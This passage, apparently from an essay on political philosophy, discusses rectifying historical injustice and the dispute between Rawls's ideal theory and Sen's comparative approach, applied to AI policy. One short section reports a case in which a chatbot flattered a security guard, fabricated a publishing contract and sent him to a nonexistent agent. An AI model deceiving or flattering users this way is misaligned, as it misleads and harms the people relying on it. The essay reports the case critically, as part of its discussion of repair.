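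Waldron also questions why a predicted choice should have the authority of an actual one. In an example from the Pomona notes, a man would have paid a singer to serenade him to sleep if he had known how soothing her voice was. He owes her nothing, because he never agreed to pay. Similarly, even if Ana would certainly have sold her farm to a neighbour in 1955, the neighbour does not own it. This is especially awkward for Nozick, because on his theory property changes hands justly only when owners actually choose to transfer it.

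A defender of Nozick can answer that rectification uses predicted choices only to measure a loss. When a driver injures a carpenter, a court can award the carpenter a year's lost wages without pretending that he did the work. This answer seems right for one carpenter and one year. Over several generations, though, the estimate consists almost entirely of choices that nobody made, and most of the people who would have made them never existed.

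### When circumstances change

Another of Waldron's objections applies even when everyone agrees about the past. He imagines two groups on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. One group starts using the other's waterhole without permission, which is unjust while both have plenty. Then the intruders' own waterhole dries up. The owners would now have to share their water even if nobody had intruded, so a use that began as an injustice has become just. Waldron calls this supersession. Harrison (2021) notes in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that Waldron applies the idea to land that white settlers took in North America, Australia and New Zealand, especially Maori land.

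In *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, Lambrecht (2025) sets out Waldron's argument about land. One group wrongfully takes another's territory, and generations later the takers' descendants have built their lives there and depend on it to survive. Waldron thinks the descendants can thereby acquire a right to the land, so removing them would be a new injustice. To decide what should happen now, people have to look at who needs the land and what else is available. They couldn't learn this from any account of what would have happened if the land had not been taken.

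Several replies accept part of Waldron's argument. In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Paul Patton argues that Waldron shows only that unjust distributions can become just in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets those conditions. Harrison separates restitution, the return of the thing taken, from reparation, which can include money, an apology or the restoration of self-government. The descendants' need for the land may rule out restitution but not reparation. Answering critics in 2022, Waldron said that supersession can be a matter of degree.

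In the abstract that the blog Turtle Talk posted in *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011), the legal scholar Douglas Sanderson disputes that these wrongs are historic, arguing that Indigenous people still suffer them. He admits that circumstances have changed and that facing the injustice will probably demand sacrifices. If he is right, a court can find a wrong by examining how a government treats people now, without reconstructing two centuries of missing history.

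### Claims that need no missing history

Lambrecht looks for a kind of claim that supersession cannot defeat, and begins by distinguishing two grounds for redress. The first is that a wrong injured a person, which usually means it left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The second is that someone wronged her, whether or not she ended up worse off. In an example Lambrecht takes from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a man breaks into a house and sleeps in the owner's bed while the owner is away. The owner never finds out and loses nothing, but the man has still wronged him.

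Lambrecht argues that claims based on injury from old injustices run into the nonidentity problem, a puzzle Derek Parfit developed. Whether a particular person exists depends on exactly when her parents conceived her. Slavery changed so many lives that, without it, nobody now alive would have been born. Lambrecht concludes that no living person is worse off than she herself would have been without slavery, provided her life is worth living.

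Changing the baseline does not help much. A person born after the wrong cannot be compared with her own condition before it, because she did not exist then. Counting people as injured only if a wrong leaves them below some decent minimum would deny a claim to the prosperous descendants of Jews who fled pogroms. It would also mean that stealing a bicycle from a comfortably off owner does not injure him.

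Lambrecht adds a causal problem. So much has happened since an old injustice that other events could have caused the same hardship without it. If a flood would have ruined Ana's farm in 1980, Leo might be just as poor even if the company had never touched it.

Lambrecht therefore favours claims based on the wrong itself, which do not depend on such comparisons. Anyone making such a claim has to explain how an old theft could wrong someone born long afterwards. One possibility is that it led to a chain of wrongs. The company owed Ana the price of a farm in 1950. It wronged her by refusing to pay, and it committed further wrongs when it refused her daughter and then Leo, who both already existed when they were refused. This also leaves less missing history to reconstruct, since the starting figure is what the farm was worth in 1950. But Lambrecht says that explaining why a person has a claim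 does not settle how much she should receive, so a court that wanted to award interest or compensation for lost opportunities would still need some baseline.

### If someone discovered the missing history

Suppose a perfectly reliable record of the missing history turned up, and it showed that Ana's son would have gambled the farm away in 1962. We would no longer need the probabilities in the table or guesses about floods. Under Nozick's principle, the company would owe Leo nothing. It seems strange that the company should keep the value of a stolen farm because of a bet that nobody placed. So Waldron's doubt about the authority of choices nobody made does not depend on our ignorance of what those choices would have been.

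Sher's argument would hold too. If the record showed a fortune made from orchards, he would still ask whose work had earned it. If a hospital now stood on the land, people would still have to decide whether to demolish it. The record might even show that Leo's parents would never have met, which would make the nonidentity problem certain rather than likely.

People would also have to decide which alternative history to use. According to the Pomona notes, Waldron asks why anyone should imagine away one injustice and leave all the others in place. Perhaps Ana's family had bought the farm from a man who stole it. Ana would own the farm if the railway had not stolen it, but someone else might own it if neither theft had happened. More evidence about what would have happened in each case cannot show which case to use. Anyone who appeals to a world without AI must also decide whether to remove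 anything else from history.

### Repairing alternatives that AI foreclosed

In a May preprint, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) extends the idea of repair to decisions that people make with AI. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change a person, are hard to reverse and leave another life unlived. Ji argues that an AI system can make a path look so certain and suitable that people feel they have chosen it, even though they never had a real chance to question it.

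One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract for him, and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. He eventually printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to demand an explanation. In a less extreme case, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, but AI is also automating the simpler programming tasks junior employees used to do.

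Ji's remedy for such failures is "counterfactual reparation", which means preserving and repairing the alternatives that an AI-mediated path closed off. Institutions would keep lasting records of the assumptions and values behind a recommendation, and would be accountable for misleading or overconfident guidance. They would also let people revisit decisions, give them second chances and help them return to paths they had left. Designers would keep other options visible before anyone made an irreversible commitment.

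Ji does not specify a baseline, and most of these measures need much less than Nozick's baseline. Keeping records requires no knowledge of what would have happened. To offer the student a second chance, a university has to know which courses were open to her when she enrolled, but not what career she would have had. Saying that the system closed off an alternative does require asking whether she would have lost it anyway. But that question is fairly narrow, since it concerns the same student in the same society without one recommendation, and comparing her with similar students who did not receive it could provide evidence. Only a question such as how she would have fared had nobody built AI would require knowing what the whole world would have been like without it.

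Compensating the guard with money would bring back the harder problems. The fictitious contract is the wrong measure of his loss, because he would not have had one if the chatbot had told him the truth. He lost months of effort and hope, and nobody knows what he would have done with them. Helping him approach a real publisher avoids having to work that out. It also avoids Waldron's worry about authority, since the guard would make an actual choice now and nobody would have to predict it.

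Changed circumstances could still make it impossible or unfair to restore the student's place on her other course. The course may have closed, or reserving a place for her may exclude a new applicant with an equally good claim. Harrison's distinction would then be useful, because the university could offer her money or retraining instead.

A second chance is also harder to interpret when the first path has changed what a person values. Suppose the student wanted to be a nurse before an AI adviser steered her towards programming, which she has since come to love. If she now declines a place on a nursing course, she may be judging soundly from experience, or her refusal may be an effect of the influence the offer was meant to repair.

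## Rawls's ideal theory and Sen's case for comparison

Nozick and his critics disagreed about how far a history that never happened can settle what people are owed today. Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about a perfectly just society, which has never existed either. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) held that people need a conception of such a society before they can reason systematically about the injustices in their own. Amartya Sen replied that people cannot use this conception to rank the options they actually have, and that they can rank many of those options without it.

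If a government judged two AI policies by how far each was from a world without AI, it would be using that world much as Rawls's followers use the just society, as a separate standard for measuring both options. This would be so even though nobody claims that a world without AI would be perfectly just. Sen does not discuss this case, but his arguments are relevant to it.

### Rawls's well-ordered society

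In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it, whether they were rich or poor, or what talents they had. He calls this imagined situation the original position. Without this knowledge, people cannot shape the principles to suit themselves. Rawls argues that they would agree on two principles. The first gives everybody the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. Liberty has priority, so a government may not take away people's freedom of speech to make them richer.

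Rawls develops these principles within what he calls ideal theory, which Kulicki explains in *Transcendental and Comparative Theories of Justice* (2010) as resting on two assumptions. The first, which Rawls calls strict compliance, is that all people and institutions are willing to comply fully with what justice demands. Everyone pays the taxes they owe, for example, and no official takes bribes. The second is that conditions are favourable, meaning that no historical, cultural or empirical obstacle prevents people and institutions from complying. The country is, for example, rich and stable enough to run courts and schools, but its people still have limited resources and disagree about religion and how to live.

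Rawls calls the resulting society well-ordered. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he describes it as one where everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that everyone else does too. Its main institutions satisfy those principles, and people have good reason to believe that they do. Citizens also have a sense of justice that usually leads them to do their part.

Nonideal theory covers what people should do when the assumptions fail. Suppose a tax would be fair if everyone paid it, but a tenth of taxpayers evade it. Nonideal theory covers whether the government may raise the rate for honest taxpayers to make up the shortfall, and how severely to punish the evaders. Rawls's examples in 1971 included punishment, just war and civil disobedience. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which extends his theory to international relations, he considers how just societies should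 deal with aggressive states and with societies too poor or disorganised to govern themselves well. He wants policies that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work.

Rawls thought ideal theory had to come first because, as Kulicki explains, practical efforts to make a society more just would lack any fundamental orientation without a conception of a just society. Reformers need to know where a series of changes should lead. They also need to know which faults are most urgent, and Rawls thought the priority he gave to liberty would help them decide. If a government proposed to reduce unemployment by censoring the press, the priority of liberty would give people a strong reason to refuse. Rawls allowed an exception only where restricting a basic liberty was necessary to create conditions in which everyone could eventually enjoy it.

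Rawls's well-ordered society is a goal, like Kant's perfect republic, and people can get closer to it by changing their laws. But changing laws cannot bring people closer to a world that never had AI. Banning AI tomorrow would produce a society that had used AI and given it up, whose members might already have changed their values. Anyone who wants to use the world without AI as a standard therefore cannot simply rely on Rawls's reason for needing a goal.

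### Sen's objection

In "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?" (2006), Sen argues that identifying perfectly just arrangements is neither necessary nor sufficient for answering urgent questions about how to advance justice. He develops the argument at length in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). *Norms, evaluations and ideal and non-ideal theory* (Jubb 2016) describes the 2006 article as the most widely shared starting point of the current debate over ideal theory.

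Sen calls theories like Rawls's "transcendental" because they try to identify arrangements whose justice nobody could transcend, or improve on. Kant uses the word differently, for inquiries into what makes experience and knowledge possible. Sen includes Hobbes, Rousseau, Kant and Nozick among the transcendental theorists, although they disagree about what perfect justice would be. He prefers a tradition that includes Adam Smith, Mary Wollstonecraft, Karl Marx and John Stuart Mill. These writers mostly compared societies that existed or could come to exist, often because they wanted to remove a particular injustice.

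One of Sen's historical examples is the campaign against slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The campaigners needed to show only that a society with slavery was much worse than the same society without it. They did not need to agree on what a perfectly just world would be like, and they did not believe that abolition would create one.

In his lecture *The Idea of Justice* (2008), published a year before the book of the same title, Sen compares the United States at the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with an alternative in which everyone was insured but all the country's other problems remained. Neither is perfectly just, so under a theory that sorted societies only into "just" and "unjust", both would be unjust, although the difference between them would matter enormously to people who could not afford treatment.

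Sen's claims about sufficiency and necessity are independent. Flour, for example, is not sufficient for making bread, but it is necessary. Someone could likewise accept that a conception of perfect justice does not by itself rank imperfect societies and still think that people cannot rank them without it. Robeyns (2010) takes roughly this position in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*.

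### Why knowing the best does not rank the rest

Sen points out that someone can know what is best without knowing how the other options compare. He illustrates this with a choice between a Picasso and a Dalí. Suppose a museum can afford only one of them, and an adviser tells its director that the Mona Lisa is the best picture in the world. Even if the adviser is right, this doesn't help the director decide which of the two to buy. If the Mona Lisa comes first in a ranking of five pictures, the other four could still be in any of 24 orders.

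Sen thinks that identifying the best option does not let people rank the others by how close they are to it, partly because options can fall short of an ideal in several ways at once. His example in *The Idea of Justice* is the liberties that Rawls's principles protect. One society might restrict speech while another holds unfair trials, and a description of a society that does neither does not settle which of the two is further from it.

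Suppose a perfectly just society would score 10 for free speech and 10 for fair trials. A society's shortfall on each is then 10 minus its score.

| Society | Free speech | Fair trials | Total shortfall, equal weights | Total shortfall, free speech counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Q | 6 | 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8 + 1 = 9 |

Q is closer to the ideal if the two liberties have equal weight, but P is closer if free speech counts double. Knowing that the ideal is 10 and 10 doesn't help us choose the weights. The scores also depend on an unstated judgement about whether banning a newspaper is a greater departure from free speech than arresting a protester.

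Sen accepts that transcendental theorists can offer some guidance on such questions. Rawls's rule about benefiting the worst-off, he grants, lets people rank imperfect societies by comparing how the worst-off live in each. But he says Rawls offers no equally definite way to compare different violations of liberty, or different failures to provide fair opportunities. Where Rawls does help, the guidance comes from his reasons for favouring an arrangement, so someone who knew only which arrangement he favoured would not have that guidance.

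Weights would not remove Sen's other difficulty, which is that the option most like the best one may not be the second best. He illustrates this with wine. A guest likes red wine best and white second, but the host has only white and a jug of red and white mixed half and half. The mixture is more like red wine than the white is, but the guest may well prefer the white.

The option most like the best one therefore need not be the second best, because how good something is often depends on how its parts work together. Suppose someone thinks that the fairest trial has a skilled lawyer on each side. A trial with a lawyer only for the prosecution resembles this ideal more than a trial with no lawyers does, in which the judge questions both sides. But it may be less fair, because the defendant has nobody to answer a skilled prosecutor.

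The same thing could happen with values. Suppose that without AI, most people would settle moral questions for themselves after much argument with friends and neighbours. Under one AI policy, people still insist on settling these questions for themselves but no longer discuss them with anyone. Under another, they usually follow expert advice. The first policy preserves independence and so is more like the world without AI, but people who refuse advice and never hear objections may form worse moral views than people who listen to good experts.

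Someone who prefers an AI policy because it keeps values close to those of a world without AI therefore assumes both that the values of that world would be good and that other values get better the more closely they resemble them. Sen's wine example casts doubt on the second assumption.

### Why people can compare options without knowing the best

Sen also denies that people must identify the best option before they can rank any others. A critic can argue that a Picasso is better than a Dalí without having an opinion about the greatest picture in the world. Sen says that in any field, a third option is usually irrelevant to a comparison between two others.

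Sen considers the objection that art is a misleading example. Few people have any idea of a perfect picture, but many philosophers think they can describe a perfectly just society. If they can, perhaps it would be wrong to ignore it. Sen replies that everyone knows Mount Everest is the tallest mountain in the world, but knowing this does not help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley.

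Kilimanjaro is about 5,895 metres high and McKinley about 6,190, so McKinley is taller by 295 metres. Comparing each with Everest, at about 8,849 metres, gives the same result. Kilimanjaro is 2,954 metres shorter than Everest and McKinley is 2,659 metres shorter, and those two gaps differ by 295 metres. Everest's height cancels out, as the unknown figure for a world without AI did when the government compared policies A and B.

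This argument shows that people can compare two mountains without referring to the highest one, but they still need a criterion, a respect in which one thing can surpass another. Here the criterion is height, and Everest is only the mountain that ranks highest by it. The government in the earlier example also used a criterion when it preferred 58% to 52%, namely that it is better for more people to settle moral questions for themselves.

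Surveyors agree on how to measure height, but there is no agreed unit of justice. A defender of Rawls could therefore say that people discover the right criteria by thinking about what a perfectly just society would be like, and some people may discover them this way. Sen can answer that people with very different conceptions of perfect justice agree that widespread hunger and illiteracy are unjust, so their agreement does not depend on a shared ideal. Each of them might still have reached that judgment from an ideal of their own, so the example is better evidence that people can do without a shared ideal than that they can do without any ideal.

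### Three children and a flute

Sen also doubts that impartial people would agree on what perfect justice is. He imagines three children, Anne, Bob and Carla, quarrelling over a flute. Anne says she should have it because she is the only one who can play it. Bob says he should have it because he is poor and has no toys, while the other two have plenty. Carla says she spent months making the flute and the others tried to take it as soon as she finished. None of the children disputes the facts the others rely on.

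Each claim would be persuasive on its own. People who want to reduce economic inequality will tend to favour Bob, and libertarians will favour Carla, because they think people have a right to what they make. Utilitarians, who want to produce as much happiness as possible, have a harder decision. Anne would probably get the most pleasure from the flute because she can play it, but Bob might gain more than a child who already has toys. They also have to consider whether children would keep making flutes that other people could take away.

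All three children in Sen's example want the flute, and an adult with nothing to gain could support any of them for a reason that does not depend on whose child it is. This is a problem for Rawls, who expected everyone in the original position to agree on the same principles once they no longer knew their own interests. If people disagree for different impartial reasons, removing self-interest will not end the disagreement. Sen notes that Rawls later partly conceded this. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls accepted that his conception of justice is only one of a family of reasonable conceptions. Sen says it is unclear how Rawls could then choose the specific institutions that a just society needs, since different conceptions would call for different institutions.

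The flute example leaves open whether there is a right answer. Someone who has thought hard about property and need may have good reason to think that Carla's claim is strongest, and Sen argues only that none of the three claims is easy to dismiss. But even if nobody can establish who should have the flute, people can still rule out some answers. Imagine a fourth child, Dan, who cannot play the flute, has plenty of toys and did not help to make it. Anne has a better claim than Dan because she can play the flute and they are equal in the other two respects. Bob's claim is also better than Dan's because he has greater need, and Carla's is better because she made the flute, with the other respects again equal.

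### Rankings that several criteria share

Sen builds his positive method on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's rankings into a ranking for the whole group. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that simple voting can fail to do this. One majority may prefer the first option to the second, another the second to the third, and yet another the third to the first, so the group has no consistent ranking. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no rational and democratic procedure can satisfy even a few mild conditions at once. Sen thinks that people can avoid most of these failures by using more information than votes provide, especially about how well or badly off different people are, and that they should not insist on a complete ranking.

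When people rank options differently, Sen keeps the comparisons on which they all agree, which he calls the intersection of their rankings. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others undecided. Sen describes this method for the rankings of different people, but it works the same way for different criteria that one person finds reasonable.

Suppose a regulator must choose a rule for chatbots that people ask for moral advice. Under rule x, a chatbot must explain the main opposing views before it recommends anything. Under rule y, it must decline to give moral advice. Under rule z, it may tell users whatever they seem to want to hear. Suppose the regulator ranks the rules by three criteria, as follows.

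- On how well informed people's moral views become, the order is x, y, z, because flattery confirms people's mistakes, while declining to answer leaves them as they were.
- On how far people reach their own conclusions, it is y, x, z.
- On how much support lonely people get when they have nobody else to ask, it is x, z, y.

The regulator can now take the rules in pairs.

| Pair | Informed views | Own conclusions | Support for lonely people | What all three share |
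|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | y | x | undecided |
| x and z | x | x | x | x is better |
| y and z | y | y | z | undecided |

The three criteria agree only that x is better than z. That is enough to rule out z, because the regulator can choose x instead. It does not show that x is the best rule, since x and y remain unranked. Sen distinguishes a best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which no other option beats. Here x and y are both maximal, and there is no best option. Comparing every pair of options therefore need not identify an ideal. This is why Sen thinks "what is a just society?" may be a poor end point for a theory of justice as well as a poor starting point.

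The regulator could get a complete ranking by counting each criterion as a vote. Rule x would beat y by two to one, y would beat z by two to one and x would beat z by three to zero, giving the order x, y, z. But there is no obvious reason to give each criterion equal weight. The regulator could split "informed views" into knowledge of facts and knowledge of arguments, which would give that criterion two votes without adding any new information. Voting could also produce Condorcet's circle if the criteria ranked the rules x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. Sen's method would then leave every pair undecided, because the three rankings don't all agree on any pair.

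A partial ordering can still be very useful in practice. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen imagines people who agree that several schemes of universal medical coverage would each be more just than the existing American system, but who cannot agree on which scheme is best. He concludes that they have good reason to reject the existing system and adopt one of the schemes. If they kept the existing system until they agreed on the best scheme, they would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old story that starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better.

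People can also agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Sen's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some critics objected that it lacked sufficient international agreement, and others that the invading governments should have been better informed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Still others objected that leaders had misled the public, or that the war was likely to increase violence. Sen believes each objection supported the conclusion that the war was a mistake, so critics could agree on that conclusion without deciding which objection mattered most. Anyone who rejected one objection could still rely on the others.

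The criteria can include how a result came about. Sen gives the example of a presidential candidate who wants to win an election fairly. For her, winning by fraud and winning an honest count are different outcomes, although she takes office in both. Sen calls an outcome described with its process included a comprehensive outcome. Two AI policies might leave the same share of people with a given moral belief, but people might come to it through argument under one policy and through flattery under the other. A regulator who used Sen's method could count this as a difference between the policies.

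The results depend heavily on which criteria people admit. If the regulator dropped the criterion about lonely people, y would also beat z, and the choice would come down to x and y. If she added users' immediate pleasure as a criterion and it put z first, she could no longer conclude even that x is better than z. Sen admits only criteria backed by reasons that survive critical scrutiny in open discussion, and people might conclude that being pleased by flattery is no reason to allow it. But this scrutiny involves judgement, which the regulator cannot get from comparing rankings.

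Sen expects some gaps in these rankings to be permanent, because information is missing or because people cannot settle how much different considerations matter. Research may close a gap if the missing information is about what a rule would do. For instance, a trial might find that lonely people talk to their relatives more when a chatbot declines to advise them. That finding could move y above z on the support criterion, and all three criteria would then rank y above z.

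Other gaps would remain no matter how much anyone knew about the options or the world without AI. In the earlier case, more people would believe in settling moral questions for themselves under policy A than under policy B. Suppose also that people would be better informed about moral questions under B. Policy A is then better for independence but worse for being well informed, so the two policies are unranked. Even if the government somehow discovered the figure for a world without AI, it would still have to decide how much moral independence to give up for better-informed moral views.

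## Replies to Sen, and the limits of aiming at an ideal

Most of Sen's critics accept that people can call one society more just than another without describing a perfect one. They dispute whether Rawls ever denied this, and whether people who compare only the options in front of them will choose well in the long run.

### What Rawls meant by "ideal"

Thomas (2012), in *Critique and Utopia*, argues that Sen and Rawls mean different things by "ideal". Rawls calls a theory ideal when it assumes that everyone complies, while Sen takes the word to mean "perfect". Suppose a planner asks how a 30 mph speed limit would work if every driver obeyed it. She assumes full compliance but doesn't claim that 30 is the perfect limit. If she then compares limits of 20 and 30 on a road where many drivers speed, she still has to distinguish what the rule requires from what drivers do. Thomas finds it hard to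 see how anyone could compare societies without this distinction.

According to Thomas, Sen accuses Rawls of thinking that every judgement that one society is more just than another must depend on a single perfect society. That would be much like inferring that all chains end at the same place because every chain has an end. Thomas denies that Rawls made this mistake. He thinks Rawls could use pairwise comparison himself when working out what to do if people don't fully comply with principles of justice.

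In *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice*, Valentini (2010) also thinks that Sen misdescribes Rawls. Rawls assumes that resources are limited and that people are only moderately altruistic, whereas Sen's label "transcendental" suggests a society beyond human reach. Rawls's principles also don't pick out one perfect set of institutions. For example, fair opportunity may require affirmative action in a society with widespread racial prejudice, but the same policy would violate fair opportunity in a society without prejudice.

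Valentini accepts that Rawls's principles define what makes a society just, but don't directly define what makes one society more just than another. But people can use them to rank many societies, because Rawls treats violations of basic liberties as worse than violations of fair opportunity, and those as worse than unjust inequalities of wealth. Valentini concedes that Rawls's theory doesn't settle how to weigh one basic liberty against another, which Sen had also pointed out. Valentini thinks this shows only that the theory is incomplete, and that Sen overreacts by calling for a different kind of theory.

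Valentini also objects that the comparisons Sen makes without a theory are the easy ones. Almost everybody agrees that arbitrary arrest is unjust. People disagree about whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some of its citizens is worse than one that leaves some of them destitute, and Valentini thinks they need general principles to answer such questions. Rawls's priority for liberty answers this one, but only for societies prosperous enough for it to apply. Sen might leave the two societies unranked. Someone who finds that unsatisfying has a reason to look for better principles, though not necessarily for a description of a perfect society.

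### Standards implicit in practice

Sen regards the philosopher G. A. Cohen as a more thorough transcendental theorist than Rawls. Cohen held that the most basic principles of justice don't depend on any facts about people or societies, and that people don't know why they think just things are just until they find these principles. Gledhill's *In Defense of Transcendental Institutionalism* argues that Sen's criticism works against Cohen but not against Rawls. By Cohen's reasoning, someone who found a Picasso beautiful would not know why until she discovered the pure essence of beauty. Gledhill calls such a standard "transcendent" because it lies wholly outside the practice it judges.

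Gledhill reserves "transcendental" for theories that start from a practice and identify what it presupposes. On his reading, Rawls starts from the judgements about justice in which people are most confident, and proposes that people judge as if they had committed themselves to principles that free and equal people would agree to in the original position. If a principle conflicts with a judgement that seems secure, either may have to change. Rawls calls this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium. Gledhill describes the approach as Kantian constructivism because it builds principles for people who regard one another as free and equal, and does not claim to discover principles that exist independently of them.

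Gledhill agrees with Sen that the campaigners against slavery did not need a shared theory of the perfect society. But he says that their comparison of societies depended on a standard that included enslaved people. A slave owner who judged societies only by how they treated free citizens might see nothing wrong with slavery. An opponent could try to change his mind by showing him that he rejected the rule of the strong everywhere else. Once people have stated the standard behind such an argument, they can ask whether it applies more widely. Some critics of capitalism, for example, have argued that wage workers are also unfree.

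Used in this way, an ideal is a framework for judging what to do now, and people need not plan to get closer to it. Gledhill compares Rawls with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that people who argue seriously presuppose a debate in which everyone can speak freely and equally. Habermas warns against treating this debate as something people could bring about, even approximately, much as Kant warned against treating an idea as an object. *Ideals of justice* (2013) similarly defends the view that justice is about how people relate to one another rather than something for them to achieve. For instance, a judge who refuses a bribe acts justly whether or not her refusal brings an honest legal system any closer.

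On Gledhill's reading, Rawls avoids much of Sen's criticism but is also closer to Sen, who already wants people to examine the criteria they use. Gledhill concludes that the two approaches are largely compatible. Rawls and Sen still disagree about how systematic the principles have to be.

### An ideal as a destination or as a source of criteria

People can treat an ideal as a goal to reach or as a source of criteria for comparing options. Suppose a city's ideal is that nobody should die on its roads. If the council tries to reach this ideal, it will look for a series of measures that could eventually bring deaths down to zero. If it uses the ideal as a source of criteria, it will compare two junction designs by how many deaths it expects from each, which it can do even if it thinks zero is impossible.

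An ideal can be used as a destination or as a standard for comparing options. Wiens (2014), in *Against Ideal Guidance*, calls these the target view and the benchmark view. A destination is a bad guide if people cannot reach it, or if getting there does more harm than arriving would justify. A standard is a bad guide if it leaves out something that matters. For example, the council could reduce deaths by making the roads so unpleasant that old people stay at home.

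Hinsch (2011) argues in *Ideal Justice and Rational Dissent* that ideal and comparative justice are not real rivals. People identify just institutions by the criteria they satisfy, and an ideal institution satisfies them fully. So anyone who compares two imperfect institutions is already using the criteria that define the ideal.

But as Sen's mountains illustrate, this link doesn't show that people must work out the ideal first. Some criteria also have no maximum. If more happiness is always better, there is no perfectly happy society, although some societies can still be happier than others. Hinsch acknowledges in a note that criteria may settle some comparisons without determining an ideal. His argument shows that people need criteria to compare societies, and Sen's method requires them too.

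Hinsch also replies to Sen's claim that the option most like the best one may not be second best. He thinks Sen's mixture of red and white wine seems close to red wine only if people consider its colour and chemistry and ignore its taste. He also discusses someone who would most like to swim the English Channel, but who should not choose to swim three-quarters of the way and drown. Staying ashore is more like a successful swim in the respect that matters most, which is survival. Hinsch concludes that once people have chosen the relevant features and weighted them properly, an option closer to the ideal is also better.

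Hinsch's reply is consistent, but it makes closeness to an ideal less useful, because people must first choose which features matter and how much weight to give each. Sen's warning therefore still applies to anyone who assumes that copying more of an ideal's most visible features is an improvement.

Hinsch is more persuasive about the limits of the flute example. Carla made the flute before anyone had to decide who should have it. A society's main institutions affect what people can make and what they may keep, so nobody can claim to have earned a share of them in the same way. Competing claims might therefore be easier to reconcile when people are choosing institutions than when they are deciding who gets a single object. This doesn't show that people will agree, and Hinsch expects disagreement about justice to continue at every level.

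### Gains that block larger gains

The American philosopher A. John Simmons defends ideals as long-term goals in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010). As Wiens explains the argument, a climber who only wants to get higher can compare nearby peaks, but one who wants to reach the highest peak has to know which it is. Simmons thinks reformers should aim for full justice and judge each step by whether it helps them achieve it. An improvement could be a mistake if it made a much larger improvement impossible.

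Hinsch compares this to a hike. The path to a summit sometimes goes down before it goes up, so a hiker who refuses every descent will stop at the first local peak, even if there is higher ground further on. One of his political examples is a fixed quota for members of a minority, which may be unfair to some applicants today but still lead to a fairer society than people could otherwise reach.

Lenin's argument against trade unionism, which Hinsch also discusses, shows the danger in such reasoning. If higher wages make workers less likely to revolt, someone who is sure that revolution will bring a just society has a reason to oppose higher wages. The workers would lose money for a society that might never exist. Hinsch is sceptical about quotas and rejects Lenin's strategy, but he thinks a theory that excluded all such reasoning would be seriously flawed.

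Thomas applies Simmons's argument to the choice between welfare-state capitalism and a property-owning democracy. A welfare state mainly uses taxes and benefits to help people who end up poor, while a property-owning democracy spreads the ownership of wealth from the start. A government might improve benefits every year yet leave ownership as concentrated as before. Thomas thinks people who only compare nearby options can overlook the larger change.

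A defender of Sen has at least two answers. The first, which Wiens attributes to David Schmidtz, is that there is no such thing as full justice for reformers to aim at. The second is that people can compare whole courses of action, including their later effects. Someone deciding whether to introduce a quota can ask what society each choice would probably lead to in thirty years. She has to know whether one of these futures is better than the other, but not whether either is the best possible. Simmons's argument therefore shows that people should look further ahead than the next step, but they need to identify the ideal only if they have already decided to aim at it.

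### Gaus's rugged landscape

Looking ahead is hard when the future society is very different from the present one. This difficulty is central to Gerald Gaus's case against ideal theory in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures possible societies as points in a landscape. Neighbouring societies have similar institutions, and the height of each point shows how just that society is. In a rugged landscape, small changes in institutions can make a society much more or less just, so there are many peaks and valleys.

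Consider five neighbouring social states with invented scores for justice.

| Social state | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 55 | 48 | 30 | 90 |

Suppose a society is at C. Moving to B would gain 7 points and moving to D would lose 18, so reformers who compare only the neighbouring states will choose B. They will then stop, because both of B's neighbours have lower scores. But E, the best state, is on the other side of D. To reach it from C, the society would have to lose 18 points before gaining 60. Moving to B leaves the society three steps from E instead of two.

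Simmons could say that these reformers needed to know about E. Gaus would agree that an ideal can be useful as a destination in a landscape like this. If the scores ran 40, 48, 55, 70 and 90, reformers could reach E by taking each available improvement, without knowing in advance that it was the best state. So people need an ideal to set their direction only when the landscape is rugged.

Gaus argues that rugged landscapes are also where people know least about the ideal. People understand their own society best, and they can make fairly good predictions about societies that differ from it only slightly. He calls this region the neighbourhood. E lies further from C than B does, so its score of 90 is less reliable than B's score of 55. Reformers therefore have to choose between a small, fairly reliable gain and a much larger one that may not exist.

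Suppose the reformers think E would score either 90 or 20, and that they could never go back. If p is the probability that it would score 90, its expected score is 90p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 70p, which exceeds B's 55 only if p is more than a half. Even then, the calculation leaves out the people who would have to live at D, some of whom might die before anyone reached E. Gaus thinks that people who insist on pursuing an ideal will repeatedly give up likely improvements for a distant and uncertain goal, which is what he means by "tyranny" in his title.

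Gaus's objection is weaker where people have good evidence about a society very different from their own. A country without public health insurance may differ greatly from one that has had it for seventy years, but its reformers can study the other country's hospitals and taxes. They may know more about that system than about a small, untried change at home. The objection is strongest against ideals that no society has come close to, such as everyone complying with the same principles of justice.

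The objection also doesn't address which criteria to use. Someone had to decide what to count before giving B a score of 55, and knowing that E is hard to predict doesn't show what justice consists of.

### The theory of the second best

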